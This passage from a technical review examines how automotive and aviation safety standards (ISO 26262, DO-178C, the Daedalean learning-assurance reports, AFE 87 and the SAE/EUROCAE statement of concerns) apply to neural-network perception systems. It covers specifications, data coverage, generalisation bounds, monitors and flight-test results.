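The statue meets the sufficient condition for being a pedestrian but fails the necessary one, which breaks the rule that a specification must allow at least one output. Salay and Czarnecki say the conditions hold only "with high likelihood", but a proof that the model satisfies its specification needs conditions that always hold. Adding the height limit to the sufficient condition would remove the contradiction.

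The invariant is also too strong as written, because it applies to every image. If the image is 1,000 pixels wide, 1,000 shifts push the pedestrian out of the picture, yet the detector would still have to report a pedestrian. The invariant needs a precondition, for example that the whole figure stays in view.

With these corrections, developers could use the constraints throughout development. They could add shifted copies of images to the training data, or choose a convolutional network, a design suited to recognising a shape wherever it appears. During training, they could penalise answers that violate a constraint, and afterwards they could try to prove that the model never violates it. In the car, a monitor could reject a "yes" for a 20-foot object.

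### The grounding problem

A computer can use the sufficient condition only if someone expresses it formally. Salay and Czarnecki write it in first-order logic, a language for statements about objects and their properties. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

```
Ped1(I) = Object(I), and I contains l, l', t, a, a', h such that
          Leg(l), Leg(l'), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a'), Head(h),
          Connected(l, l', t, a, a'), l ≠ l' and a ≠ a'
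```

The formula omits the standing posture and does not require the head to be connected to anything. A reviewer could correct both mistakes, but the computer would still have to identify which pixels form a leg. Legs can be in trousers, under a skirt or behind a parked car, so "leg" is no easier to specify in terms of pixels than "pedestrian", and the same is true of arms, torsos and heads. The formula therefore defines one unspecifiable concept in terms of others, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem.

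Salay and Czarnecki suggest using a specification language closer to the image, such as a wire-frame figure that a computer can fit to the pixels. Researchers have detected pedestrians this way with Deformable Part Models, which represent an object as a set of parts that can move relative to one another. Developers train these models partly on examples, but Salay and Czarnecki still accept them as specifications because people can interpret them. However, if a detector and such a model disagreed about an image, either could be wrong.

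Some constraints largely avoid the problem. A computer can shift an image by one pixel without knowing what a pedestrian is, and it can estimate an object's height from distance measurements once it has separated the object from its background. But to check that snow does not change the answer, developers need a function that adds snow to an image, and the report suggests using another neural network for this, which brings the problem back. The constraints that are easiest to check therefore tend to contain the least information about what a pedestrian is.

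### Specifying the data

The second part of the amended 6.4.1 is a specification for the data used in training, validation and testing. It matters most where the partial specification does not determine the answer, as with wheelchair users. The data must cover the range of possible inputs, and higher-risk inputs must be better represented so that the model makes fewer errors on them.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest dividing the inputs into groups and sampling their combinations, as testers do for conventional software. For a pedestrian detector, four postures, three light levels and three kinds of weather would give 36 combinations. The specification could require several hundred images of wheelchair users in the rain at night, even if a test car would rarely encounter that combination. People can sort images into these groups without a formal definition of a wheelchair, which mostly avoids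 the grounding problem.

An amended clause 6.4.8 requires developers to verify that the two specifications together cover the inputs adequately. New requirements then have them check the collected data against its specification and quantify the remaining uncertainty. The report does not say how much coverage is adequate at each ASIL, so assessors would have to decide.

### Conventional software around the model

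If developers cannot provide enough assurance about the model, they can add error-detection and error-handling mechanisms around it under clauses 7.4.14 and 7.4.15. Range checks work as they do for any software. Plausibility checks and external monitors can enforce only the partial specification, so they could catch a lamp post classified as a pedestrian but not a failure to detect a wheelchair user.

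One of the report's designs adapts the simplex architecture, in which a simple, safe component can take over from a more capable one. When the pedestrian detector's confidence is low, the car uses a rule that treats any object under 8 feet as a pedestrian. The rule is a reasonable precaution in that case, but it would be useless as the main detector because it also classifies every litter bin as a pedestrian. If the detector confidently misses a wheelchair user, the rule does not take over.

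This failure matters less in another design, the safety envelope. A programmed obstacle detector provides all the safety-critical outputs, and the trained detector can only improve the car's behaviour within the limits set by the programmed one. Salay and Czarnecki describe the aim as guaranteed safety with a zero error rate, although the result would still depend on the sensors and on the programmed detector being correct. This design works only where the stricter obstacle requirement is acceptable.

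### Failures on known test inputs

Clause 9.4.3 requires unit tests to demonstrate, among other things, that the software provides the specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki infer that, at every ASIL, each failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment. ISO 26262 tolerates some random hardware failures but does not extend this tolerance to software, because programmers can eliminate every error on a known input.

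Trained models normally have some test errors. If a detector is right on 99.9 per cent of 50,000 test images, engineers have 50 failures to assess. Some may be mislabelled images, and others may be harmless. The engineers can add the rest to the training data, but those images then no longer provide an independent test. They need new test images, on which the retrained detector will probably make new mistakes. Retraining can also cause errors on images that the detector previously got right.

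Salay and Czarnecki address this by deriving a maximum acceptable error rate from the safety requirements and the ASIL. If testing cannot bring the rate down far enough, the surrounding architecture must handle the remaining errors. They do not give a rate for any ASIL or explain how an acceptable rate fits with their strict reading of 9.4.3. One could reconcile the two by assessing every failure individually and also limiting the total.

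A pedestrian detector could pass its tests by measuring brightness if the images with pedestrians happen to be brighter than the others in the data set. Under one new requirement, MLFS1, developers must therefore show that the features a model uses are causally related to its output. Under another, MLTE1, they must analyse test results and validate the reason for each pass or failure.

This requires engineers to know how the model reached its answer. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish explanations of a model's actual reasoning from justifications, which are learned descriptions of how a person might defend the same answer. They accept only explanations as safety evidence. MLTE1 therefore depends on progress in interpretability, as do the reviews in 8.4.5.

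For structural coverage under 9.4.5, the report suggests neuron coverage or an adapted form of MC/DC, without showing that either measure finds dangerous errors. It usefully requires that any tests developers add to raise coverage comply with the data set specification. Otherwise, developers could activate neurons that earlier tests missed by using images that no car camera would produce.

### What the 2018 edition changed

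This report and the earlier Waterloo study by Salay and colleagues both assess the 2011 edition. ISO published the second edition in December 2018, four months after the report. Its list of main changes includes requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles, more detailed objectives, and guidance on model-based development and fault tolerance, but does not mention machine learning.

The coding guidelines moved from 5.4.7 to 5.4.3 and gained a ninth topic, concurrency (tasks that run at the same time). The title of Clause 9 changed from "Software unit testing" to "Software unit verification", a broader term that includes reviews and analysis. Some grades also changed. For example, semi-formal notations for unit design went from highly recommended to recommended at ASIL B.

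The second edition of ISO 26262 affects Salay and Czarnecki's assessments most through its changes to fault tolerance. It merges requirements 7.4.14 and 7.4.15 and deletes their tables. It mentions the fault tolerance mechanisms in notes instead, and developers choose among them based on a safety analysis. Ten of the 83 methods that Salay and Czarnecki counted therefore no longer have a recommendation level. This gives developers more freedom to design a monitor around a trained model.

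Developers must still derive software safety requirements from the system design, so the difficulty with 6.4.1 remains. A revision of ISO (2018) is in development.

### How Swedish practitioners judged the standard

Swedish companies examined ISO 26262 in the SMILE research project, whose partners included the research institute RISE, the truck maker AB Volvo and Volvo Cars. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund et al., 2018) reports on the project's six workshops with automotive experts, a review of 64 papers and a survey of 49 practitioners.

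The workshops used a camera-based animal detector as their example. A missed animal could lead to a collision, while a false alarm could make the car brake in front of following traffic. Participants talked mostly about robustness, though they usually meant no more by it than "something you can trust". They also raised questions about ISO 26262 that they could not answer:

- Is a neural network a software unit or a larger component?
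- Can developers treat its misclassifications as hardware failures, and do the standard's target values for hardware then apply?
- What does complete test coverage mean for a network, and how much is sufficient?
- Which measures of accuracy should the requirements specify?

Misclassifications are only weakly comparable to hardware failures, although treating them as such would offer a way around the strict reading of 9.4.3. Random hardware failures in different cars are largely independent, whereas a frozen network that misclassifies an image will do so again whenever it receives the same image, as will every other car with that network, so a second copy of the network would provide no protection.

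Participants in the workshops favoured a "safety cage", a monitor that checks whether each input resembles the training data. If an input does not, the monitor switches to a "safe track" that contains no machine learning, so developers could apply ISO 26262 to that part as usual. Borg and colleagues expect the monitor to use a neural network, so developers might have to show that this second network was safe too. The monitor would also miss errors on inputs that resemble the training data.

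The survey ran in July and August 2017. Of its 49 respondents, 20 worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared for verifying safety-critical machine learning. Robustness was the challenge they most often rated extremely important, and they considered simulated test cases the most promising solution, whereas academic papers more often proposed formal methods, control theory or probabilistic methods. Respondents came from the project's contacts and LinkedIn groups, and none considered themselves a machine learning expert, so their answers are better evidence of how prepared they thought their organisations were than of which techniques work.

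Henriksson and colleagues found their two functional safety experts through another SMILE workshop. The experts answered in writing and then gave separate interviews of 48 and 30 minutes. Besides their proposals on training and sensitivity, both recommended tests that detect when the model is uncertain or outside its training domain. The experts had received Salay and colleagues' comments with the list of methods, so their answers are not an independent check on the Waterloo verdicts. The two Swedish studies also share two authors, Borg and Englund.

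Borg and colleagues conclude that closing the gap probably requires new standards rather than incremental updates to ISO 26262. ISO later published a separate document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. Salay and Czarnecki chose to amend Part 6, but twelve of their fifteen changes are new requirements, mostly about data, model selection, training and testing, that could equally well form a separate standard.

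Borg and colleagues also recommend that car makers learn from aviation. In their review, the 29 papers from 2002 to 2007 were mostly about adaptive flight controllers, and the 25 from 2013 to 2016 were mostly about cars. Aviation's experience with configuration management and requirements for neural networks should transfer fairly well, but its methods for verifying what a network has learned may not, because those flight controllers did not have to interpret camera images.

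## The Daedalean reports with EASA and the FAA

The flight controllers in the earlier aviation studies used measurements such as airspeed and pitch. From 2019 to 2021, the Swiss company Daedalean studied networks that interpret camera images, first in two projects with EASA and then in one with the FAA. These projects developed learning assurance, a set of activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in a network's data and training. They also produced the W-shaped process, which puts those activities in order.

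### The systems and the authors

EASA and Daedalean published their first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN I), in March 2020. Its example is a system that uses a camera to guide an aircraft to a runway. The second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), came out in May 2021 and gained an appendix in January 2024. Its example is a system that detects other aircraft and drones. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) returns to the landing system and describes flight tests of it. The FAA made this report public in May 2022, according to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*.

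Six EASA and seven Daedalean authors wrote CoDANN II, with one principal author from each organization. All 16 authors of the FAA report worked for Daedalean, which planned to certify the landing system as a product. The FAA sponsored the research and sent observers to the flight tests, but the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. CoDANN II has a similar disclaimer about future approvals.

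EASA said when it published CoDANN I that the project had relied on certain assumptions and one specific use case, and that the next step was to generalise the results. A year later, EASA (2021) said the first project had shown that neural networks were feasible in safety-critical applications. The earlier statement is the better guide, because a study of one landing system cannot show that neural networks are feasible for other functions.

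All of this work concerns frozen networks, whose weights do not change in use. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude systems that keep learning in operation, and add that the FAA study of adaptive systems by Wilkinson and colleagues does not apply to their system. In CoDANN II, only the ground computers need to calculate weight updates.

The landing system combines two kinds of neural network with conventional software. A camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second, and a detector network finds the runway in them. The system crops each image to the runway and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network, the runway extractor, estimates six quantities that describe the runway's shape in the image, such as the point where its edges would meet. Conventional software combines these with the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. A filter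 smooths the results over time.

The extractor consists of four similar networks with about 2.25 million parameters each. The system averages their outputs and treats differences between them as a sign of uncertainty. It is meant for marked, hard-surface runways in daylight, with visibility of at least 4 km. It gives guidance from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, so it does not cover touchdown.

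### Software requirements and data requirements

Under ARP4754A, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, engineers divide the system requirements between hardware and software items. Balduzzi and colleagues keep this division and add a third category, data requirements, which describe the network's inputs, outputs and operating conditions.

For example, one software requirement is that the extractor must process an image in less than 5 milliseconds. Developers handle it under DO-178C, like any other software requirement, or under DO-254, the hardware equivalent, if a dedicated chip processes the images. One data requirement is that the extractor must identify runways in images with a brightness between 30 and 140. Developers use it to choose the training, validation and test images. No item may consist only of data requirements, because nobody could verify such an item independently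 of the hardware or software that runs the network.

Seven of the 11 sample requirements in the report define conditions in which the extractor must identify runways, but none specifies a permitted error. Read literally, they require it to succeed every time. Developers set target error values in a later step of the W-shaped process and are supposed to derive them from the system requirements. Under DO-178C, high-level requirements should be verifiable, so they should include these targets.

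### The steps of the W-shaped process

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | System requirements | Software, hardware and data requirements |
| Data management | Data requirements | Separate training, validation and test sets; methods for detecting unsuitable inputs |
| Learning process management | Requirements for the network | Error measures and targets, candidate designs, training software and hardware |
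| Model training | Candidate designs, training and validation sets | One trained model, with a record of the experiments |
| Learning process verification | Trained model, test set | Measured performance and an analysis of failures |
| Model implementation | Trained model | Inference model, converted for the onboard computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | Inference model, onboard computer, data sets | Evidence on accuracy, running time and memory use, including with the surrounding software |
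| Independent data and learning verification | Records from all earlier steps | Confirmation that developers used the data correctly and that it matches the requirements |
| Requirements verification | Integrated item and its requirements | Results of normal and robustness tests |

The first descent of the W runs from requirements to model training. The W then rises to learning process verification at its middle peak, descends to implementation, and rises back to the requirements. The second descent moves the network to a different computer, whereas in the York lifecycle, which was also drawn as a W, it put corrected rules back into the network.

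Developers can go back to an earlier step, for instance to collect more images, but they must check that doing so does not invalidate the evidence they already have.

Data management starts with the operating space, which covers every image the camera could produce within the system's limits and how likely each one is. For the extractor, Daedalean collected more than 200,000 images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Trained staff labelled them by hand at about 20 seconds each, or roughly 1,100 hours in total. The company also generated 30,000 synthetic images. It produced about 100 million training samples by cropping, rotating and otherwise altering the training images.

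The developers could accept or reject a batch of labels after inspecting a sample, but could not correct individual labels themselves. Every stored file set has a checksum and lists the checksums of the file sets it came from, so an investigator could trace a weights file back to the original flight recordings.

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate training with four experiments on the detector. In the first, the error fell on the training images but rose on the validation images, a sign that the network was memorising its training data. They then simplified the network and varied the images more, but the error was too high on both sets. After two more rounds of changes, the network reached its target.

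Choosing between versions in this way gradually fits the network to the validation images too. The process therefore calls for a test set that developers do not use until they have chosen a model. Daedalean did not prepare one for this project, citing time, cost and the early stage of the design, and used the validation sets instead.

Some of those sets were much harder than others. The table gives an example for the runway's left-right angle, one of the six quantities, after 275 training cycles.

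| Left-right angle | Images held back at random from the recorded landings | Runways absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 0.4° | 1.7° |
| 95th percentile error | 1.8° | 6.6° |
| Errors within one reported standard deviation | 78% | 22% |

Many of the randomly chosen images were probably easy, because the network might have trained on others taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. On new runways, the network was much less accurate and also greatly underestimated its errors. If its uncertainty estimates were accurate, about 68 per cent of errors would fall within one standard deviation, but only 22 per cent did there. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that it had memorised some features of the training runways and needed further development.

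### What happens to the DO-178C objectives

CoDANN I and II examine how existing guidance applies to neural networks and how to fill the gaps, but they mainly propose a whole process. Balduzzi and colleagues come closer to a gap analysis by comparing learning assurance with DO-178C, but they assess each Annex A table as a whole, not its individual objectives.

| DO-178C table | What applies to the network | Additional evidence |
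|---|---|---|
| A-1: planning | Plans must also cover data and learning | Plan for Learning Aspects of Certification, data plan, standards for network design |
| A-2: development | Developers produce data and a network as well as code | Data requirements, data sets, design document, labelled weights file |
| A-3: high-level requirements | The usual verification | None |
| A-4: design | Reviewers examine the network's design and its data | Review records, report on how well the data covers the requirements |
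| A-5: code | The final network must meet its performance guarantees | Performance analysis |
| A-6: testing | Testers use an independent test set | Results from the training computer and the onboard computer |
| A-7: verification of test results | Reviewers check that the test set covers the operating conditions | Review records, data coverage report |
| A-8 to A-10: configuration management, quality assurance, certification liaison | The usual processes | None |

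The four tables that need no additional evidence contain 21 of the 71 objectives at Level A. These objectives correspond to "met as written", although the missing error limits in the sample requirements could cause problems under A-3. The other 50 objectives are in tables where the network needs extra evidence, but the comparison doesn't separate the objectives the network meets from those that need adapting and those that no longer make sense.

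Elsewhere, Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can interpret the individual weights. Several objectives in A-4 and A-5, including those on tracing code to low-level requirements and checking that it complies with them, therefore lose their meaning for the learned function. Developers also learn little about the function from the structural coverage in A-7. All these objectives still apply to the inference software, which developers write from requirements in the usual way.

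For the learned function, the main substitutes are a performance analysis and a study of data coverage. The coverage study, which resembles the one Cheng and colleagues proposed, can show that nobody tested the network in low sun, for example. However, DO-178C is also meant to show that software does nothing beyond its requirements. If a row of hangars always appears near the runway in the data, a network that locates runways partly by the hangars could perform well on every image, even when the data set covers all the required conditions.

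### The generalisation bound

Dmitriev and colleagues considered it impossible to verify all the behaviour that results from a large weights file. Learning assurance relies instead on a statistical argument about errors on new inputs. Slides by EASA call this "generalisation guarantee" a crucial characteristic of learning assurance. Balduzzi and colleagues give its typical form:

P( E_out(f̂, m) − E_in(f̂, m, D_train) < ε ) > 1 − δ

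The symbols have the following meanings:

- f̂ is the trained network, which approximates f, the function that gives the right answer for every image.
- m measures how far the network's answer is from the right one.
- D_train is the training set, which contains n examples drawn at random from the operating space.
- E_in is the network's average error on those examples.
- E_out is its expected error on new images from the same operating space.
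- ε is the largest acceptable difference between E_out and E_in.
- δ is the accepted probability that the difference is larger than that.
- P is the probability over all the training sets that developers might have drawn.

Suppose m is 1 when an answer is outside its tolerance and 0 otherwise, so that the average error is the share of wrong answers. If a network is wrong on 1 per cent of its training images, then under the guarantee with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, its error rate on new images would be below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

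The inequality does not say how small ε can be for a given amount of data. The simplest case is a finished network checked on n independent images that played no part in its development. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives:

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Each of Daedalean's validation sets contained about 2,000 images. With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is √(3.00/4,000) = 0.027. A network that is wrong on 1 per cent of these images would therefore have an error rate below 3.7 per cent on new ones. If developers used the same images to choose the best of ten networks, ln(1/δ) would become ln(10/δ), and ε would rise to 0.036.

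A guarantee based on the training images is much weaker, because training can produce any of a vast number of networks. If each of the extractor's 2.25 million parameters takes up 32 bits, the network has 2^72,000,000 possible versions. Replacing the ten in the formula with this number gives a logarithm of about 50 million. Even with 200,000 independent images, ε would be √(50,000,000/400,000), or about 11. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound rules out no error rate. Reducing ε to 0.01 would require about 250 billion images.

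Mathematicians have found tighter bounds than this simple count gives, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that generalisation is complex, particularly for neural networks. A separate test set avoids most of the problem, so the lack of one matters more.

The images must also be independent. One landing lasts about 90 seconds and yields 540 images, many of them nearly identical. A validation set of 2,000 images made up of whole landings recorded at this rate would cover only about four landings. Treating each landing as one independent sample would raise ε from 0.027 to 0.61. That is probably too pessimistic, since distance and viewing angle change during a landing, but counting every image as independent is far too optimistic.

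E_out is also an average, so it can be low even if the model fails on nearly every image of one runway. The filter can smooth out scattered mistakes, but it cannot correct an error that persists for a whole approach.

Finally, the guarantee covers only images from the operating space, so the design includes an out-of-distribution detector, a monitor that rejects unsuitable images. It checks properties such as brightness and contrast, as well as the four networks' uncertainty estimates. On new runways, these estimates understated the networks' errors, so a monitor that relies on them could accept images it should reject.

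### From the training computer to the aircraft

CoDANN II deals mainly with what happens after training. Cima and colleagues distinguish the learning environment (the computers and software used for training) from the inference environment (those on the aircraft, which must work in real time and meet safety standards).

Developers usually have to convert the network to a different format, and may also prune it by removing some connections or quantise it by storing its numbers less precisely. Even small changes can alter the network's answer. Suppose a network reports a runway when 0.54x − 0.46y is greater than zero. For x = 0.50 and y = 0.55, the result is 0.017, so it reports a runway. If developers round both weights to 0.5, the result becomes −0.025 and the network no longer reports one.

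Developers can try to prove that each conversion preserves the network's performance, or they can evaluate the converted network again on the data sets. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that re-evaluation reduces the need to show that the training software and hardware worked perfectly, because the evidence comes from the network that will fly. This is a sensible way to avoid qualifying many commercial training tools, but it still depends on correct evaluation software and independent test data.

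The FAA project hardly tested this part of the process. Daedalean's prototype ran on a commercial computer similar to those used in training, so the networks needed a format conversion but no pruning or quantisation. The company did not develop the flight software to DO-178C or use production hardware intended to satisfy DO-254.

The prototype also used a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations in parallel. Appendix B of CoDANN II examines whether GPUs could comply with EASA's guidance on airborne electronic hardware (AMC 20-152A) and multi-core processors (AMC 20-193). On a multi-core processor, programs can delay one another by competing for the same memory, which makes it harder to establish the longest time a calculation might take. GPUs have far more parallel units that share memory. Manufacturers also design most GPUs for other markets and disclose little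 about their internal design, so an applicant may struggle to obtain the evidence that hardware guidance requires.

The appendix analyses the challenges of compliance, according to EASA's web page for the report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. The 2021 edition left out the appendix for confidentiality reasons, and it became public in January 2024. Balduzzi and colleagues expect that production systems will probably replace the GPU with a field-programmable gate array (a chip with configurable circuits) or a custom chip.

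### Explanations as evidence

Cima and colleagues also survey methods for explaining a network's behaviour and identify two main uses. During development and after the system enters service, explanations can help engineers check whether they have described the operating space correctly. In flight, explanations can help the crew use the system. For example, the traffic detection system can show the pilot a small picture of what it has detected, so the pilot can check that it is an aircraft.

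Balduzzi and colleagues used explanations to find out which parts of an image the runway extractor relied on. They blurred one small square at a time and measured how much the calculated position changed. The extractor responded most to the runway's corners and edges and to the horizon. In another test, blurring the runway nearly always caused larger errors than blurring the background, although the researchers marked several intervals for further study.

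This method could expose a network that relies on hangars. The horizon result also suggests checking the data, because mountains might hide the horizon at some airports. But the test shows only where the network is sensitive on the images engineers examine, and it does not turn the weights into requirements a reviewer could trace.

A pilot can easily check part of the landing system's output without knowing how the network produced it, because the display draws the runway's estimated outline over the camera image. If the outline fits the runway in the image and the database has the right runway width, the calculated position will be about right. But the report also considers a fully autonomous aircraft, where nobody on board would make this comparison.

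### Two flights in Florida

Daedalean demonstrated the prototype on 31 March 2021 in a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing. The two flights included 18 approaches and two final landings. FAA observers checked whether the outline matched the runway, how far away the runway was when the system found it, and whether the system lost track of it. Afterwards, Daedalean compared the calculated positions with GPS data, which it assumed to be accurate to about 10 metres.

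| Runway | Approaches in training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Guidance on all, with brief interruptions when the pilot deliberately turned sharply |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Guidance on two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Guidance on all, despite glare |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance on all, but starting later as the light faded |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | 2 final landings | Guidance on the first, none on the second, in low light |

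On the first approach, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. During the sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds because its computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. On the two failed approaches to Vero Beach 12L, a parallel runway came into view first. The system flagged its estimates as too uncertain and gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly misidentified a river with two bridges as a runway.

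On the first approach to runway 12R at Vero Beach, the system underestimated the aircraft's distance and altitude because the database had a slightly wrong width for the runway. Learning assurance for the network would not have caught this error in conventional data, so the error belongs in the safety analysis of the whole system.

The FAA pilots noted that the system failed to detect the runway in the evening, although they could see it. Balduzzi and colleagues reply that the last landing was well outside the operating limits, which require the sun to be at least 5 degrees above the horizon. The out-of-distribution detector was meant to recognise unsuitable conditions, but Daedalean had switched it off because it was unfinished.

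The project also aimed to find out whether the system could serve as a backup when GPS fails. The prototype used GPS to help select the runway before each approach, so the flights did not show that the system could work without GPS from the start. The planned out-of-distribution detector would also use a rough position from another system, such as satellite navigation, to check that the aircraft was within the operating limits.

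Five of the seven approaches to unfamiliar runways received guidance. That is encouraging for a prototype, but the sample is far too small to estimate reliability. Even if all 18 approaches had been independent and successful, the true failure rate could have been as high as 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Whether learning assurance meets the FAA's intent

One goal of the project was to verify that the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification and development assurance processes. In their summary of outcomes, Balduzzi and colleagues say that the process produced evidence of generalisation, validated performance on unseen data and led to explanations and mitigations for the observed shortcomings. They do not say in the summary whether the FAA considered its intent satisfied. They promise a conclusion in the introduction, but the last chapter is the safety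 assessment.

The evidence in these reports shows that a company can follow the process and use it to find real weaknesses, such as the poor results on new runways, but not that the process can support an approval. Balduzzi and colleagues describe their work as a detailed overview rather than a full certification exercise, because of its limited scope and confidentiality. According to their comparison with DO-178C, tables A-6 and A-7 call for results from an independent test set and a review of that set, and the project had neither.

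The FAA planned to use the results in developing its certification policy, and EASA had already drawn on the two CoDANN projects for its first guidance on machine learning.

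## Industry groups' findings on aviation standards

In 2020 and 2021, three groups of manufacturers, regulators and researchers published findings on whether aviation's standards could cover machine learning in general: a research cooperative in Texas, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, and a workgroup in Toulouse. The joint committee went on to draft a new standard, although there were precedents for writing a supplement to DO-178C instead.

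### AFE 87

The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) is a research cooperative at Texas A&M University. *AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) presents the findings of AVSI's machine learning project. The project's members came from Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell, Saab, Thales, NASA and the FAA, which supplied seven people. EASA did not take part.

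The project's certification and machine learning specialists reviewed more than 150 papers, drafted a development process and studied monitors that could limit a network's behaviour in flight. They avoided specific implementations, so they did not judge objectives one by one as Wilkinson and colleagues had. The report attributes its conclusions to the whole project.

US airworthiness rules require equipment to perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions. For a neural network that uses a camera, these include snow, icing, unusual viewing angles and a scratched lens. DO-178C helps an applicant meet that rule by linking each part of the software to a requirement. Redman and colleagues warn that a learned component may be unable to satisfy the objectives for low-level requirements, implementation, integration and verification. Like earlier analysts, they attribute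 this to the fact that nobody can interpret the network's weights, which also prevents traceability and coverage analysis from ruling out unintended functions. They compare measuring code coverage of the program that runs a network to judging the quality of several operating systems by testing the hypervisor that lets them share a computer.

Whether existing aviation standards suffice depends on how developers use machine learning. If they use it only as a design aid, for instance to tune a flight controller's gains, they can fix the gains and verify the controller by conventional methods. If a trained model flies with fixed weights, they also need evidence about data and training. Redman and colleagues expect most early applications to use fixed-weight models. They advise developers to retrain models on the ground rather than let them learn in flight, and to have each update recertified.

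### Why errors in a network affect the whole system

Under ARP4754A, the guideline for aircraft systems, engineers estimate how often hardware fails but do not assign a failure rate to software. They assume instead that the work done at the required assurance level keeps design errors from contributing to a hazard.

Redundancy depends on the assumption that failures are independent. If two computers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour, and their failures are independent, the chance of losing both in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if both run the same network, they will make the same mistakes, so the hardware calculation no longer describes the risk of losing the function. Redman and colleagues conclude that replication strategies may need to change for systems with machine learning. The problem therefore affects the safety assessment of the aircraft as well as DO-178C.

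Mathematical proof could restore some of the lost confidence. Redman and colleagues describe Reluplex, a tool that proves properties of networks with ReLU activation functions. It worked on networks for an airborne collision avoidance system with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons, but a simple network for recognising handwritten digits can have 630,016 such neurons. A later tool, ReluVal, was up to 200 times faster than Reluplex, and its successor, Neurify, was 20 times faster than ReluVal.

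Multiplying those figures gives a 4,000-fold speed-up, but adding just 12 ReLU neurons could cancel that gain in the worst case. Each neuron has two possible states, so 12 more can multiply the number of combinations by 2¹² = 4,096. Practical tools rule out many combinations without checking them, but Redman and colleagues say nobody had yet demonstrated the techniques on real systems.

Another option is a monitor built to existing standards that switches to a simpler backup when the network behaves unsafely. Redman and colleagues doubt that a monitor could check a specification such as "correctly classifies images 93% of the time", because the right answer is unknown in flight. If the classifier helps an aircraft avoid obstacles, the monitor could instead check that the aircraft keeps a safe distance from them, but this requires another reliable way to detect the obstacles. Such an alternative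 may not exist where machine learning provides a function that conventional software cannot.

Two of the project's arguments are weaker. A frozen network that performs the same arithmetic in the same order gives the same answer to the same image, even if nobody understands its internal states. Redman and colleagues nevertheless say that claims of repeatability may be impossible to trust because people may not fully understand those states. They also compare pruning a network's least influential weights with removing dead code, but dead code never runs, whereas a weight that contributes little on most images could matter on a rare one.

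Overall, they find current guidance "necessary but insufficient". Any software or hardware that implements machine learning should still meet the intent of existing standards, but applicants need additional guidance for what the network has learned. They recommend new community standards on curating training data, training models, making a safety case and using simulation.

### The Statement of Concerns

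SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 worked together on additional guidance for machine learning in aviation. Their membership grew to more than 500 engineers, including some from Airbus, Boeing, Thales, the FAA, EASA and NASA. Both SAE and EUROCAE develop standards by consensus, and regulators took part so they could later recognise the result.

The group's first task was to produce a statement of concerns about current standards within six months, according to EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*. SAE issued the statement as AIR6988 on 30 April 2021, and EUROCAE issued it as ER-022 in May. EUROCAE describes the document, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), as a gap analysis with a list of concerns.

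SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) has a published scope that covers software, hardware and system development standards for airborne and ground-based systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues name the standards in their account of the document. Most have both an American and a European number:

- Airborne software: DO-178C/ED-12C.
- Airborne hardware: DO-254/ED-80.
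- Aircraft system development: ARP4754B/ED-79B.
- Aircraft safety assessment: ARP4761A/ED-135.
- Air traffic ground systems: DO-278A/ED-109A and ED-153, both on software assurance.

For system development, Bezzecchi and colleagues give the current edition. In 2021, the committee was working with its predecessor, ARP4754A.

The table summarises six concerns from the document and compares each with what conventional development expects and what a new standard would need to provide.

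| Concern | Expectation | Conflict | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development assurance | A disciplined process finds errors in explicitly specified behaviour | Data-driven specifications and probabilistic techniques introduce uncertainty | Assurance that covers the learning process |
| Data-driven development | Engineers trace requirements through an explicit design | Data, not a written design, determines what the model does | Requirements for the data and the model |
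| Training data | Written requirements describe the intended behaviour | Gaps in the data can produce unintended behaviour | Criteria for complete, correct and representative data |
| Unintended behaviour | Conventional verification reveals functions nobody asked for | Such behaviour is harder to predict and detect | Additional verification methods and limits on operation |
| Explainability | Reviewers can follow the design and its reasoning | Designers and users may be unable to interpret the model | Explanations that suit engineers, crews and investigators |
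| Integration | Conventional systems behave deterministically | Engineers describe the model's performance with probabilities | Ways to include that uncertainty in safety analysis, monitoring and logging |

The second and third concerns lead to a logical problem if developers treat the data set as the specification. Suppose every training image for the runway detector shows a dry runway. A detector that fails in snow would then satisfy its specification, and developers would have nothing to compare the data with to show that it was incomplete. They therefore need a separate requirement, such as "detect runways in light snow", to check the data against. The AFE 87 members similarly concluded that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification.

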